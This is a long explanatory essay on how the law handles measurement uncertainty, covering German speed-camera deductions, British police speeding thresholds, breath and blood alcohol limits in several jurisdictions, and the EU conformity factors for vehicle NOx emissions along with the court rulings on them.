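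This right covers only information that already exists and is recognisably relevant to the alleged offence, or that the driver at least has sensible grounds to think is relevant. In its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2023), the Constitutional Court (BVerfG) declined to hear a complaint about a device that had stored no raw data, because the driver had not shown in enough detail how this made the trial unfair. Drivers have therefore not established a right to be measured by a device that stores such data.

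Drivers often request the whole series of measurements from a session, the device's traffic statistics, or the share of measurements it discarded. In its 2023 paper, PTB considers all of these useless for checking a single reading. It compares them to a petrol pump's records of other customers' purchases, which don't show whether your own bill is correct. Unusual values are little evidence of error, since a car once passed PTB's own reference installation at 130 km/h where the limit was 70. Even a reading of 100 km/h for a tractor might be correct, because some tractors on German roads can legally do 105.

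According to PTB, anyone who suspects a defect in a particular unit should request the formal re-test that German law provides. A design flaw shows up only when the device is compared with an independent reference, which is the purpose of type testing. Some devices store extra values, such as a vehicle's position at various moments, but PTB does not test their accuracy. It adds that if these values could expose a false reading, the device could already use them to discard that reading.

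PTB is convincing about random errors, because the error in one car's reading has no bearing on the next. Its argument is weaker for systematic errors. PTB stresses that a verified device always measures in the same way, so a fault that adds 10% to one car's speed would probably add 10% to many others. A sudden 10% rise in all the readings at a familiar site would be a good reason to re-test the device, though it would prove nothing about one driver. PTB also argues that no demonstrably implausible readings are known, but by its own account, nobody could demonstrate one at the roadside without a reference. A later re-test may miss an intermittent fault, and PTB approved the devices it is defending.

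There are still practical reasons to limit access. A complete series can cover a year and contains the faces and number plates of thousands of other people. It also includes files that the authority had to reject. PTB found that outsiders who claimed that one device, the ES3.0, misread cars with LED lights had mistakenly analysed such files. From what PTB has heard, drivers who obtain a whole series rarely find anything useful in it.

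### Britain's "10% plus 2"

British drivers also get some leeway, but most of it comes from police enforcement policy rather than the accuracy of the device. Type approval sets the maximum error allowed for a device. The "10% plus 2 mph" formula comes from National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) guidance on when police should act. Under the 2025 guidance, they should normally act from 35 mph where the limit is 30, and from 79 mph where it is 70. Driving at 31 mph in a 30 mph zone is still an offence, and an officer may decide to act on it.

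The Metropolitan Police in London used to allow drivers 10% plus 3 mph over the limit, and later changed this to 10% plus 2 mph. In a 30 mph zone, this lowered the speed at which drivers faced action from 36 to 35 mph. The force had decided to act against more drivers, although the law had not changed and the devices had not become more accurate. A force can make such a decision because of its workload or its views on road safety, but a true measurement margin should change only if there is new evidence about the size of the errors.

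The British margin is also much larger. The British threshold of 79 mph, about 127 km/h, is 9 mph or more than 14 km/h above the limit, while a German authority would subtract 4 km/h at that speed. The British margin affects only whether the police act. A driver caught at 35 in a 30 mph zone faces a charge based on 35, whereas a German authority bases the charge on the reduced figure, however fast the driver was going.

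German authorities also have discretion, because a camera's operator sets the speed above which it takes pictures, but they keep this separate from the deduction. When a single number covers both uncertainty and leniency, as the British threshold does, outsiders cannot tell how much of it is for uncertainty. A police force that wants to be stricter might then unknowingly reduce the part that protects innocent drivers.

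### What a fixed deduction depends on

A single deduction can work for millions of readings partly because speed is a physical quantity that two instruments can measure as the same vehicle passes. If their readings differ by more than their uncertainties allow, at least one reading is wrong.

PTB can also measure that quantity independently. Its current reference installation uses pressure-sensitive sensors in the road, while the devices under test may use radar or lasers, so the two are unlikely to share errors. Without such a reference, PTB could overlook a systematic error larger than the 3 km/h that the authorities subtract.

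Finally, PTB tests the limit on the error before anyone uses the device to issue a fine, so neither the police nor the driver can change the deduction in a particular case. The limit holds only as long as conditions on the road resemble those in the test, so the police must follow the manual and the software discards doubtful measurements. It also helps that drivers have little influence over the size of the error. PTB lists laser jammers among the causes of discarded measurements, so a driver who uses one may escape a reading altogether, but the 3 km/h limit still holds for the readings that remain.

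## Breath and blood alcohol: a margin in the limit, in the evidence or nowhere

Drink-driving law has the same problem as speed enforcement, but with higher stakes. In many places, driving with an alcohol level above a set figure is a crime in itself, and the blood or breath test used to prove it may be slightly wrong. Jurisdictions differ in where they allow for this error. Germany's limit already includes a margin. Judges in Alaska used to subtract a margin from the reading, until the legislature stopped them. In Washington State, drivers can present the uncertainty to the jury, and in Minnesota a reading at the limit can be enough to convict.

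### Germany: a safety addition in the limit

A German driver with 1.1 per mille (parts per thousand) of alcohol in the blood is "absolutely" unfit to drive, which means a court needs no evidence of how the person drove. The Federal Court of Justice set this limit by taking 1.0, the level at which it considers a driver unfit, and adding a safety addition of 0.1 for measurement error. In effect, 1.0 is the legal limit, 1.1 is the acceptance limit and the guard band is 0.1.

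The size of the addition comes from a trial that compared the accuracy of many laboratories. From the results, the Federal Health Office calculated in 1989 that random and systematic errors together came to just under 0.05 per mille in the worst case. The court doubled this figure to be safe, and in 1990 it lowered the limit from 1.3 to 1.1 per mille. For drivers whose blood was tested by a laboratory that had not yet passed such a trial, it temporarily set a larger addition of 0.15.

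BGH (1999), case 4 StR 106/99, concerned a driver whose measured blood alcohol was exactly at the limit. A laboratory analysed his blood twice by each of two methods. The enzyme method gave 1.03 and 1.11, and gas chromatography gave 1.13 both times, for a mean of 1.10. The driver argued that the four values were too scattered and that the court should therefore apply a limit of 1.15. Their standard deviation is about 0.048 by the usual formula, while the 1989 report had assumed at most 0.03.

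The court upheld the use of the mean. Results count if the highest and lowest values differ by no more than 10% of the mean and the laboratory confirms that it has passed the comparison trials. Here the difference was 0.10, within the permitted 0.11.

The court's main reason was that four values are weak evidence of a laboratory's precision, which is correct. If the errors are independent and normal and a laboratory's true standard deviation is exactly 0.03, the standard deviation of the four values will exceed 0.03 by chance in about 40% of samples. However, the 10% rule uses the same four values and is mainly a looser test. The same laboratory would fail it in about one in 20 samples at this alcohol level.

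The court also pointed out that closely grouped values can all be wrong in the same direction. The 10% rule offers some protection against this because it compares two different methods, whose results in this case averaged 1.07 and 1.13. Finally, checking the standard deviation would usually require an expert, which the court thought disproportionate for such a common offence.

German courts subtract nothing from the mean because the limit already includes the margin. The rule is simple, but better measurement helps the prosecution only if the court lowers the limit, as it did in 1990.

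### Alaska: a deduction that judges made and legislators removed

*The Right to Challenge the Accuracy of Breath Test Results* (Clark, 2013) describes how Alaska's courts introduced a deduction for measurement error that was later removed. In the 1980s the state's limit was 0.10 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath, and a driver named Barcott had a reading of exactly 0.10. Just before his test, an officer had checked the instrument twice with a control sample of 0.103, and it had shown 0.104 and 0.097. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that the state had to prove a level of 0.10 after allowing for such errors, so Barcott kept his licence.

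In a second licence case, *Haynes* (1993), the court put the instrument's margin of error at 0.01. From then on, the state needed a reading of at least 0.11, in criminal cases as well. But the court added that legislators could disregard the margin in the rules for revoking licences. In 1996 they passed a law under which the "working tolerance" of an approved and properly calibrated instrument no longer affects the result, and applied it to criminal cases too.

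The change decided the case of a driver named Bushnell, whose reading was 0.109. Under the earlier rule, the state would have had to subtract 0.01, leaving 0.099, and the charge would have failed. Under the new law, he was over the limit. Bushnell objected that the police department could now approve an instrument with any margin of error. The Alaska Court of Appeals answered in 2000 that the legislators had known the instrument's long record and had implicitly accepted an error of 0.01.

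Clark, a former Alaska public defender, argues that the law violates the right to present a defence. He imagines a woman with a reading of 0.080, the current limit. Her bartender and twenty other witnesses confirm that she drank four beers, too little to take her above 0.070. She may call them to testify but may not explain to the jury how a properly working instrument could have shown 0.080.

The best argument for the law, which Clark also discusses, is that a reading of 0.080 is as likely to be too low as too high, so evidence about the margin only leads the jury to speculate. That argument may be good enough for revoking a licence, where the state only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. It is weak in a criminal trial, because an even chance of innocence is a reasonable doubt.

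The law also covers errors that are not random. In a 2012 case, the instrument had consistently read 0.004 to 0.008 above its control samples. The Court of Appeals treated this as irrelevant because it was within the working tolerance, although the driver's reading of 0.214 would have been far over the limit even if corrected. Clark points out that such an instrument reads about 0.006 too high, with a random error of about 0.002. The police could measure and subtract the 0.006, so there is much less reason to ignore it than to ignore the random error.

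### Washington State: should the jury see the uncertainty?

In 2008, three judges of the King County District Court excluded all breath results in the county because the state toxicology laboratory's work was unreliable. The laboratory reorganised and won accreditation. In 2009 it adopted a method, developed by its analyst Rod Gullberg, for calculating the uncertainty of individual breath tests, but it gave out the figure only on request. In the eleven months to August 2010 it did about 650 of these calculations, while police carried out 25,000 to 30,000 tests.

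Two drivers, Leslie Fausto and Brett Ballow, asked the same three judges to exclude their results because the state had not reported the uncertainty. The judges heard five days of testimony and agreed in September 2010. The King County District Court's *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements* begins with detailed findings about the instrument, the DataMaster. It could stay in service with a systematic error, or bias, of up to 5% in either direction. Technicians measured the bias of each instrument at least once a year, but nobody corrected the readings for it. The correction is simple. If an instrument reads b per cent too high and shows Y, then

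corrected value = Y / (1 + b/100).

Two readings that average 0.082 on an instrument that reads 5% high become 0.078, which is below Washington's limit of 0.08.

In one of the real results in the order, a driver's two readings averaged 0.1505, just above another statutory threshold of 0.15. The laboratory's 99% confidence interval, corrected for bias, ran from 0.1387 to 0.1608, with its centre at 0.1498. If the errors follow a normal curve, the standard uncertainty is about 0.0043 and the probability that the driver was over 0.15 is about 48%. A juror who saw only the 0.1505 would conclude that the driver was probably over the threshold, but the laboratory's figures make it slightly more likely that the driver was not.

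The judges relied on due process, which guarantees a fair trial, on the discovery rules, which require prosecutors to hand over evidence that may help the accused, and on Washington's evidence rules, which admit expert testimony only if it helps the jury. They reasoned that jurors tend to trust machines and that a single number looks final to anyone who does not know it stands for a range. They compared reporting only that number to presenting DNA evidence, where Washington courts do not let an expert testify that two samples match without estimating how often a match would occur by chance.

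The remedy was fairly mild. The state could use any breath result if it supplied the confidence interval both before and at trial. The judges did not require a deduction from the reading or set a level of confidence for conviction. Courts in Nebraska (1978) and Hawaii (1980) had gone further and refused to treat a reading as proof if the margin of error could bring it below the limit.

A higher court in the county reversed the order, and the Washington Court of Appeals upheld that reversal on 29 July 2013 in *State of Washington v. King County District Court West Division*, no. 67456-1. Nobody had challenged the findings about measurement, and the appeal judges repeated several of them, but they objected to the order on legal grounds. A Washington statute lists eight conditions for admitting a breath test, and the district judges had in effect added a ninth. Among other things, the statute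 requires that the operator be authorised, that the driver not have eaten, drunk or smoked for 15 minutes, and that a control sample read between 0.072 and 0.088. Once the state produces evidence that a test met the eight conditions, any other doubt affects only how much weight the jury gives the result.

The Washington Court of Appeals also relied on what forensic toxicologists accept. They routinely used breath results without intervals, and the witnesses knew of no other breath-test programme in the country that reported uncertainty. Gullberg had written the only two publications on how to calculate it. DNA evidence was different because scientists did not accept a match without a probability. A trial judge could still exclude an unreliable result in a particular case, but could not exclude every result without an interval. Drivers who want the jury to consider uncertainty have to raise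 it themselves.

The argument from the statute is strong, because the legislature had said which defects keep a result out of court. The argument from professional practice is weaker. The district judges' complaint was that forensic laboratories did not report uncertainty when other sciences did, and the omission being nearly universal does not show that it is harmless. By 2013 the laboratory was calculating and publishing intervals for all its instruments, so drivers in Washington can at least get the figure if they or their lawyers know to look for it.

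### Minnesota: a reading at the threshold is enough

Daniel Brazil crashed into a parked car in November 2015 and gave two breath samples, which read 0.164 and 0.175. He admitted to being over 0.08 but denied having reached 0.16, where a more serious charge applies. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld his conviction in December 2017 (*State of Minnesota v. Daniel Patrick Brazil*, FindLaw).

The state's expert testified that the 99% range for Brazil's result was 0.1504 to 0.1886, and agreed that a third test could have fallen anywhere in it. The average of the two readings, 0.1695, is at the centre of that range. On the same assumptions as before, the standard uncertainty is about 0.0074 and the probability that Brazil was over 0.16 is about 90%. To be 99% sure of that, the state would have needed an average of about 0.177.

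The outcome depended on how the court classified the evidence. When a conviction rests on circumstantial evidence, Minnesota's appeal courts ask whether any rational explanation other than guilt remains, and a one-in-ten chance might well qualify. For direct evidence, they ask only whether the trial judge could reasonably have reached the verdict. The court held that a breath result is direct evidence of alcohol concentration, just as a ruler gives direct evidence of length. It reasoned that every measurement is imperfect and that the state does not have to prove that the whole range lies above the threshold. The comparison has some merit, but if a ruler can be off by one centimetre, a reading of 16.4 is also poor evidence that something is over 16 centimetres long.

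Minnesota does give drivers a small benefit when it reports results. The laboratory uses the lower of the two readings and drops the third decimal, so Brazil's result became 0.16. The expert described this as giving the most benefit to the driver. But dropping the third decimal doesn't help at a two-decimal threshold, because every reading from 0.160 to 0.169 still counts as 0.16. Using the lower reading helps more, but how much depends on how far apart the two readings happen to be. Brazil's lower reading was 0.0055 below the average of his two.

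Drivers in Minnesota can also ask for the uncertainty. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2019) quoted a test printout that gave an email address at the state laboratory for these requests.

### What a breath test is supposed to measure

These disputes are partly about what the law requires a test to measure. Alcohol impairs driving by acting on the brain, which it reaches through the blood, so early laws limited blood alcohol. A breath test estimates the blood level on the assumption that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of air from deep in the lungs. Breath results are stated per 210 litres because, at this ratio, that volume holds as much alcohol as 100 millilitres of blood. If a driver's true ratio were 1,900, a breath result of 0.080 would correspond to a blood level of only 0.072.

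Breath also changes from one exhalation to the next. Clark describes a Minnesota driver whose first sample read 0.131 and 0.132 when the instrument analysed it twice, and whose second read 0.119 and 0.121. Readings of the same breath differed by at most 0.002, while the two breaths differed by about 0.012. The King County District Court likewise found that the largest source of uncertainty was sampling, which includes the driver's breathing pattern and the temperature, volume and flow of the breath. A better instrument would therefore remove only a small part of the uncertainty.

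Many legislatures responded by changing the measurand. Alaska, for example, added a limit for drivers of 0.08 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath alongside its blood limit. Under the breath limit, a driver's own ratio of blood alcohol to breath alcohol no longer matters, because the breath level defines the offence.

Some legislatures did the same with time. Alcohol levels rise and fall after drinking, so a test at the police station may not show the driver's level while driving. Washington's offence therefore refers to the level within two hours after driving. Alaska's refers to the level at a test within four hours, and it is no defence that the alcohol had not yet reached the blood while the person was driving.

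At the extreme, a legislature can make the reading itself the offence. Delaware's statute treats the test result as the driver's actual concentration, whatever the margin of error. In 1999 the Alaska Court of Appeals interpreted the "working tolerance" law in much the same way, holding that a driver's true level was no longer relevant once the reading reached the limit. It backed away from that interpretation in 2002, admitting that it had not spoken "carefully enough".

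If the law defines the offence by the instrument's reading rather than the driver's true alcohol level, measurement uncertainty is no longer a legal problem. But guilt may then depend on which instrument the police use. Clark describes two instruments within Alaska's tolerance, one reading 0.008 too high and the other 0.008 too low. A driver with a true level of 0.080 would get 0.088 on the first and 0.072 on the second.

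Defining the offence by the breath level avoids that problem, provided the law still treats the reading as evidence that may be wrong. It gives legal certainty, since courts no longer need an expert on each driver's physiology, and the police can measure the forbidden quantity directly. A legislature could do the same for AI by defining a model's ability as its score under a fixed protocol.

The new definition cannot establish that the driver was impaired. The Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Austin River Keller* (2024) repeats the state's long-standing view that there is a "reasonable and substantial relationship" between breath alcohol and impairment, but this is a statement about drivers in general. Austin Keller had driven into a ditch, yet he walked and talked so normally that at first neither the deputy nor the medics noticed anything unusual about him. He showed none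 of four signs of impairment when standing on one leg, one of eight when walking a line, and all six in a test of his eye movements. His breath alcohol then measured 0.116 to 0.117, well over the limit of 0.08.

Washington and Alaska keep a separate offence of driving under the influence, for which the state must prove impairment. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that drivers charged with this offence must be allowed to argue that their alcohol had not yet taken effect, even though this argument is no defence to a charge based on the breath level. Redefining the measurand had made the evidence irrelevant to the breath-level charge, but it was still relevant to whether the driver was impaired.

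### Two samples that must agree

According to *The Science Behind Breath Testing for Ethanol* (Workman, 2014), thirty US states require two breath samples. Many of them also require the two results to be within 0.020 of each other. In Washington, each result must be within 10% of the mean of all the results.

The main purpose of taking a second breath sample is to detect alcohol in the mouth, for example from a burp or mouthwash, which can produce a high reading in someone who is sober. Mouth alcohol fades quickly, so it should affect the two samples differently. Instruments also try to recognise it from how the alcohol level changes during a single breath, but Clark cites laboratory tests in which the DataMaster did so only 52% of the time, which makes a second sample a useful check. Averaging the two readings also reduces random error.

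The agreement rules are fairly loose. For a mean of 0.080, Washington accepts results from 0.072 to 0.088, so one sample can be clearly under the limit and the other clearly over it. The German rule for blood is twice as strict. It limits the difference between the highest and lowest values to 10% of the mean, while Washington allows 10% on either side of the mean.

Even a simple rule of this kind can cause years of litigation. Keller's instrument, a Dräger Alcotest 9510, analyses each of two samples in two ways. State regulations called for rounding the mean of the four results to four decimals before calculating the 10% limits, but the manufacturer had programmed the instrument to truncate it. The difference almost never matters, but results of 0.109, 0.112, 0.134 and 0.134 would be valid if the mean is truncated and invalid if it is rounded. A district court nevertheless excluded every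 result from these instruments in Kitsap County. The Washington Supreme Court reversed that decision in April 2024 because the law does not require the instrument to do the calculation, and the state can do it correctly by other means.

Comparing two samples does not detect systematic errors, because they affect both. For example, both results will be wrong if the driver has an unusual ratio of blood alcohol to breath alcohol, or if the instrument reads too high. In Washington, D.C., badly calibrated equipment gave results about 20% too high, and hundreds of drivers were wrongly convicted before the fault was discovered in 2010. Analysing a sample by a second method, as the German laboratories and the Dräger instrument do, can reveal an error in one of the methods. Detecting an error common to both methods requires a test against a known standard.

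Breath-testing instruments are checked against a control sample. If the information about that sample is wrong, the check is unreliable, even if two breath samples from the same instrument agree perfectly. In October 2025, Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension found that police operators had entered the wrong data for the control gas cylinders in several instruments. The errors may have affected 108 cases in one county and 38 in another, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *BCA orders immediate statewide inspection of DWI testing instruments* (2025). In a third county, a defence lawyer discovered from body-camera footage that an officer had not changed a cylinder that was recorded as changed. MPR News' *Hundreds of DWI cases in doubt after breathalyzer goof* (2025) reports that this invalidated 73 tests, and that the bureau suspended all 220 of the state's instruments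 until each had been checked.

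## Vehicle emissions: a multiplier on the limit and a change of test

Portable instruments that measure a car's exhaust on the road are much less accurate, relative to the limit, than a speed camera. European regulators allowed for this by multiplying the limit by a "conformity factor", which led to a dispute over whether they had changed the limit. They also introduced a new laboratory test in the same month. The two changes are easy to confuse, but the road test needed a margin for uncertainty, while the laboratory test changed what a car's official figures meant.

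### Two new tests in 2017

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in the EU, a national authority has to approve its design. For a long time, the exhaust test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), in which a car on rollers follows an artificial speed pattern for about 20 minutes. Diesel cars that met the limit of 80 mg of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre in the laboratory emitted 700 to 800 mg on average in real driving, according to the European Commission's 2019 Q&A, *Clean Mobility*. Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues (2018), in *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty*, attribute the gap to the unrealistic cycle and to defeat devices, which weaken a car's emission controls outside the test.

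*Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the two tests that new models have had to pass since 1 September 2017. In the laboratory, the WLTP replaced the NEDC, mainly to give buyers more realistic figures for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2). In the road test, a driver takes the car onto public roads for 90 to 120 minutes with a portable measuring system attached, mainly to check NOx and particles. Conformity factors apply only to the road test.

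### The factor in numbers

The limit of 80 mg/km for diesel cars comes from the Euro 6 standard, which Parliament and the Council adopted in 2007. Petrol cars have a limit of 60. On the road, a car fails only if its result is above

acceptance limit = conformity factor × legal limit.

| Factor | Diesel (mg/km) | Petrol (mg/km) | Period for new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 | 126 | from September 2017, if the manufacturer asked for it |
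| 1.5 | 120 | 90 | planned for January 2020 |
| 1.43 | 114 | 86 | from January 2020 |
| 1.1 | 88 | 66 | from September 2023 (Euro 6e) |

The factor of 1.5 never became compulsory, because the Commission lowered it to 1.43 before it was due to apply. The Euro 7 standard, which the EU adopted in 2024, keeps the limit of 80 mg/km for diesel cars and again combines laboratory and road tests.

These margins are far larger than those in speed enforcement. The German deduction of 3 km/h is 6% of a 50 km/h limit, whereas the first conformity factor allowed a reading 110% above the limit. Only part of that 110% was to allow for instrument error.

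### How the Joint Research Centre estimated the instrument margin

In the laboratory, a technician collects diluted exhaust in bags and analyses each bag once, directly after calibrating the analyser. A portable system has to measure both the NOx concentration and the flow of exhaust every second, on a moving car. It then calculates the emissions per kilometre as

E = k × Σ cᵢqᵢ / d,

where cᵢ is the concentration in second i, qᵢ is the exhaust flow in that second, d is the distance driven and k is a constant for the fuel. An error in any of the three measured quantities affects the result.

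The Joint Research Centre's *Preliminary Uncertainty assessment* (2015) started from the accuracy that the rules required of each component. This gave uncertainties of 8% for concentration, 4% for flow and 4% for distance. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(8² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 10%.

The laboratory test itself has an uncertainty of about 3%. The Centre assumed that the Euro 6 limit already allowed for this, and counted only the other 7 percentage points. It then added at most 3 points for errors in matching the flow and concentration signals in time, and at most 20 for drift, a shift in the analyser's zero point during the drive. The total was at most 30%, which would justify a factor of 1.3.

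The law set the margin at 0.5 instead. Giechaskiel and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Centre, call this a conservative estimate. The 2015 figure assumed that drift builds up gradually and that the engine is no larger than 3 litres. In less favourable cases, the error could exceed 30%.

The Centre's first review of the margin, in 2017, showed how much depends on this assumption. The rules now allowed a drift of 5 parts per million, half as much as before, a change that the instrument makers themselves had supported. All other errors together came to about 12%, or roughly 10 mg/km at the diesel limit. If the drift grew steadily during the trip, it added up to 10 mg/km. If the analyser jumped by the full 5 parts per million in the first second and stayed there, it added up to 25 mg/km for large engines or city driving. The margin was therefore either

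(0.12 × 80 + 10) / 80 ≈ 0.24

or

(0.12 × 80 + 25) / 80 ≈ 0.43.

The factor of 1.43 corresponds to the second case, which the paper calls an extreme assumption. In 384 checks, the average drift was less than a tenth of what the rules permitted. The calculation also includes only drift that makes a car look dirtier than it is, so that no clean car would fail because of the instrument.

This is guarded rejection, which is an odd choice for type approval because the manufacturer is asking for permission to sell. Under the ISO 14253-1 convention, the uncertainty would count against the manufacturer, so the same margin of about 34 mg/km would put the acceptance limit for a diesel car at 46 mg/km instead of 114.

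A single multiplier also fits some cars better than others. Drift adds roughly the same number of milligrams whatever the limit, so it makes up a larger share of a low limit. For petrol cars, the 2017 method gives a margin of 29% to 54%, but the same factor of 1.43 applied to them. For heavy engines, US regulators add a fixed allowance to the limit instead of multiplying it. This allowance fell from 600 to 200 mg per kilowatt-hour as instruments improved. It still rose from about 23% of the standard to over 60%, because the standard fell by a larger proportion.

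Better evidence has since reduced the European margin. During 2018 and 2019 the Centre measured drift on the road with instruments from four manufacturers, and concluded that a factor of 1.32 would be enough (DieselNet, *JRC publishes assessment report on PEMS measurement uncertainty*, 2020). A year later it lowered its estimate to 1.23. DieselNet's *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021) gives two reasons: the flow meters had proved more accurate in city driving, with an uncertainty of 7.5% instead of 10%, and the Centre had changed how its method treats drift.

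In its announcement of the new estimate, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*, the Commission gave its long-term aim as a conformity factor of zero. It must have meant the margin, since a factor of zero would forbid all emissions. The law kept the margin at 0.43 for two more years and then cut it to 0.1, well below the Centre's 2021 estimate. If that estimate is still right, manufacturers now bear some of the measurement uncertainty and have to design their cars to stay further below the limit.

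### The part that gave manufacturers time

The first factor, 2.1, was the sum of 1 for the limit, 0.5 for the instrument margin and another 0.6. The Commission later told the EU's General Court that the 0.6 was for statistical uncertainty, because the result of a road test depends on the route, the traffic and the weather. A drive in Estonia on a summer afternoon could give quite a different result from one in Luxembourg on a winter morning.

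Most of the 0.6 looks like extra time for manufacturers. It applied only if they asked for it and only for a few years, although the weather would vary just as much afterwards. The Commission expected this uncertainty to shrink as manufacturers designed new models with the road test in mind. That is plausible if results vary because a car's exhaust treatment works well only in some conditions, but that would be a fault in the car rather than uncertainty in the measurement.

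The number was also negotiated. The Commission had proposed factors of 1.6 and 1.2, according to DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018), but experts from the member states agreed on 2.1 and 1.5 in October 2015. In *EU must withdraw carmakers’ ‘license to pollute’*, the environmental group Transport & Environment blames the increase on lobbying by carmakers. The Commission had some technical support for 2.1, because modelling by the Joint Research Centre had produced a range of 1.6 to 2.2, but there was little experience with real road tests to check that range against.

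Differences between trips could justify a lower factor as well as a higher one. The Joint Research Centre noted in 2015 that a single trip covers only some of the conditions in which a car must perform, so a car that pollutes too much in other conditions might pass. It suggested that a lower factor could allow for this, and a higher one for unreasonably demanding trips.

There was still a good case for a transition. A diesel car that emitted 700 mg/km needed a three-quarters cut to reach even 168 mg/km, and manufacturers had to improve their catalysts or fit them to models that had none. The road test also worked. The Joint Research Centre has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015. Most of the older diesels exceeded their limits, some emitting several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules stayed within the road limits that applied to them.

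Many manufacturers did not need the extra room. T&E analysed 307 road results that manufacturers had published for newer diesel cars and found that 87% were below 80 mg/km both in the city and over the whole trip. In 59 tests, the result was below 20 mg/km. This suggests that a factor of 2.1 was more generous than most models needed. It does not show that every model could have met 80 mg/km in 2017, because these are the manufacturers' own tests and the cars reached the market after the factors had been announced.

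### The cities' challenge

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were struggling with polluted air, asked the General Court to annul the factors. They argued mainly that the Commission had no power to set them. The 2007 regulation allowed the Commission to lay down test procedures and amend "non-essential elements", but left the emission limits to Parliament and the Council. The Commission had introduced the factors in its own regulation in 2016. Parliament and the Council did not use their power to block that regulation, but they had not adopted it as legislation either.

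The General Court of the European Union ruled for the cities on 13 December 2018, in case T-339/16 and two joined cases. It held that the NOx limit is an essential element of the 2007 regulation and that cars must comply with it in real driving. It found that the Commission had in effect changed the limit, which it had no power to do, by letting cars emit up to 168 or 120 mg/km in the road test (*Press Release No 198/18*, 2018).

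The judges added that the factors would have been too large even if the Commission had been allowed to set some. Suppose the instrument shows 120 mg/km. If it can be wrong by as much as the Commission claimed, the car may be emitting as little as 80, which is just legal, or as much as 160, which is twice the limit. The judges also rejected the argument about Estonia and Luxembourg, since the limit is the same in both countries. They observed that the usual remedy for statistical uncertainty is a more representative test or more tests, and the Commission had been developing the procedure since 2011.

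The court annulled only the factors and left the rest of the road test in place. To avoid legal confusion, it kept the factors in force until twelve months after the appeal period ended or an appeal was dismissed.

The European Commission appealed, and in 2019 it proposed that Parliament and the Council put the same factors, 2.1 and 1.43, into legislation. In its explanation of the proposal, it wrote that the court had not questioned the technical need for the factors. This is a generous reading, given what the judges had said about their size. Tatì (2020), in *Cities’ Legal Actions in the EU*, sees the cities as wanting the factors discussed in a more suitable setting, which the proposal would have provided.

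Germany and Hungary also appealed. Bobek (2021), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*, advised the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to dismiss all three appeals. The appellants had argued that the road test was added to the laboratory test, so it could only have made the rules stricter. Bobek accepted that the road test had probably improved matters in practice, but he thought it should be compared with what the law had required all along, full compliance with the limit, rather than with the cars on the market in 2016.

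On 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside in joined cases C-177/19 P, C-178/19 P and C-179/19 P, for a reason unrelated to uncertainty. A city can challenge an EU regulation of this kind only if the regulation directly affects its legal position. The General Court had believed that EU law prevented cities from banning cars that had passed the road test. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022), however, the relevant directive governs the sale of new cars, and cities remain free to restrict local traffic to protect the environment. The regulation therefore did not directly affect the cities' legal position, and their actions were inadmissible.

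So the factors stayed in force throughout. The Commission no longer needed new legislation to preserve them, and it introduced the lower factor for Euro 6e through another of its own regulations. The highest court never decided whether the Commission had changed the limit.

### When a margin becomes a change of the limit

The General Court tried to draw the line by form. A coefficient that multiplies the limit necessarily changes it, the judges wrote, whereas a correction to the reading for the instrument's possible errors does not. The arithmetic does not support this distinction, because

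y ≤ 1.5 × 80 is the same condition as y / 1.5 ≤ 80.

If the Commission had told laboratories to divide every road reading by 1.5 instead of multiplying the limit, the same cars would have passed. The German deduction from speed readings likewise has the same effect as a higher acceptance limit, but nobody regards it as a change to the speed limit.

Size is a better criterion, and the court used it too. Bobek said more generally that a lenient enough test makes the limit impossible to check or lets cars exceed it without consequence. But leniency is a matter of degree. Any acceptance limit above the legal limit lets some illegal cars pass, so using size as the criterion requires deciding how many are too many.

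A margin for uncertainty should be based on evidence about measurement error, and should change when that evidence changes. The instrument margin largely meets this standard. The Joint Research Centre published its calculation, named the assumption that mattered most, and revised the figure after testing it. Choosing the worst case for drift was still a policy decision, because it determined who would bear the consequences of the uncertainty, but anyone could see the choice and its effects. The additional 0.6 does not meet the standard, because it was based on what manufacturers could build by a certain date. That may be a good reason to relax a limit temporarily, but it has little to do with the accuracy of a reading.

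This also suggests who should set each part. An agency with technical expertise is well placed to estimate an instrument's errors and update the figure every year, which a legislature could hardly do. A temporary relaxation for industry changes how much pollution the law tolerates, so whoever set the limit should decide on it. The 2007 regulation divided the work roughly this way. The dispute arose because the factor of 2.1 combined both parts in one number, much as the British speeding threshold combines measurement error with leniency.

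The strongest objection to the General Court's ruling is that there may have been no single limit to change. DieselNet, a technical information service on engine emissions, argues that emissions depend so heavily on how a car is driven that a limit has meaning only together with its test. On this view, 80 mg/km on the NEDC and 168 mg/km on the road are limits on two different quantities, and the second was much harder to meet. The court answered that the 2007 regulation requires manufacturers to limit emissions effectively "under normal conditions of use". If emissions in normal use are the measurand, the NEDC measured them badly and the 168 mg/km limit was a relaxation.

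The text of the regulation supports the court, but the legislators had chosen the number 80 when the NEDC was the only test, so they applied a number set for that test to driving in general. Lawmakers can avoid this mismatch by stating whether a limit applies to the result of a particular test or to behaviour in general and, if it applies in general, by checking that the number makes sense outside the test.

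### Translating CO2 targets from the old test to the new one

When the WLTP test replaced the NEDC, the NOx limit stayed at 80 mg/km, but regulators treated CO2 differently. Each manufacturer has a CO2 target for the average of all the new cars it sells in a year, rather than a limit for each car, and pays a penalty for exceeding it. The EU-wide target of 95 g/km was set for NEDC results. The WLTP is longer, faster and more realistic, so it usually gives a higher CO2 figure for the same car. Keeping the target at 95 would have made it considerably stricter, even though no one had decided to tighten it.

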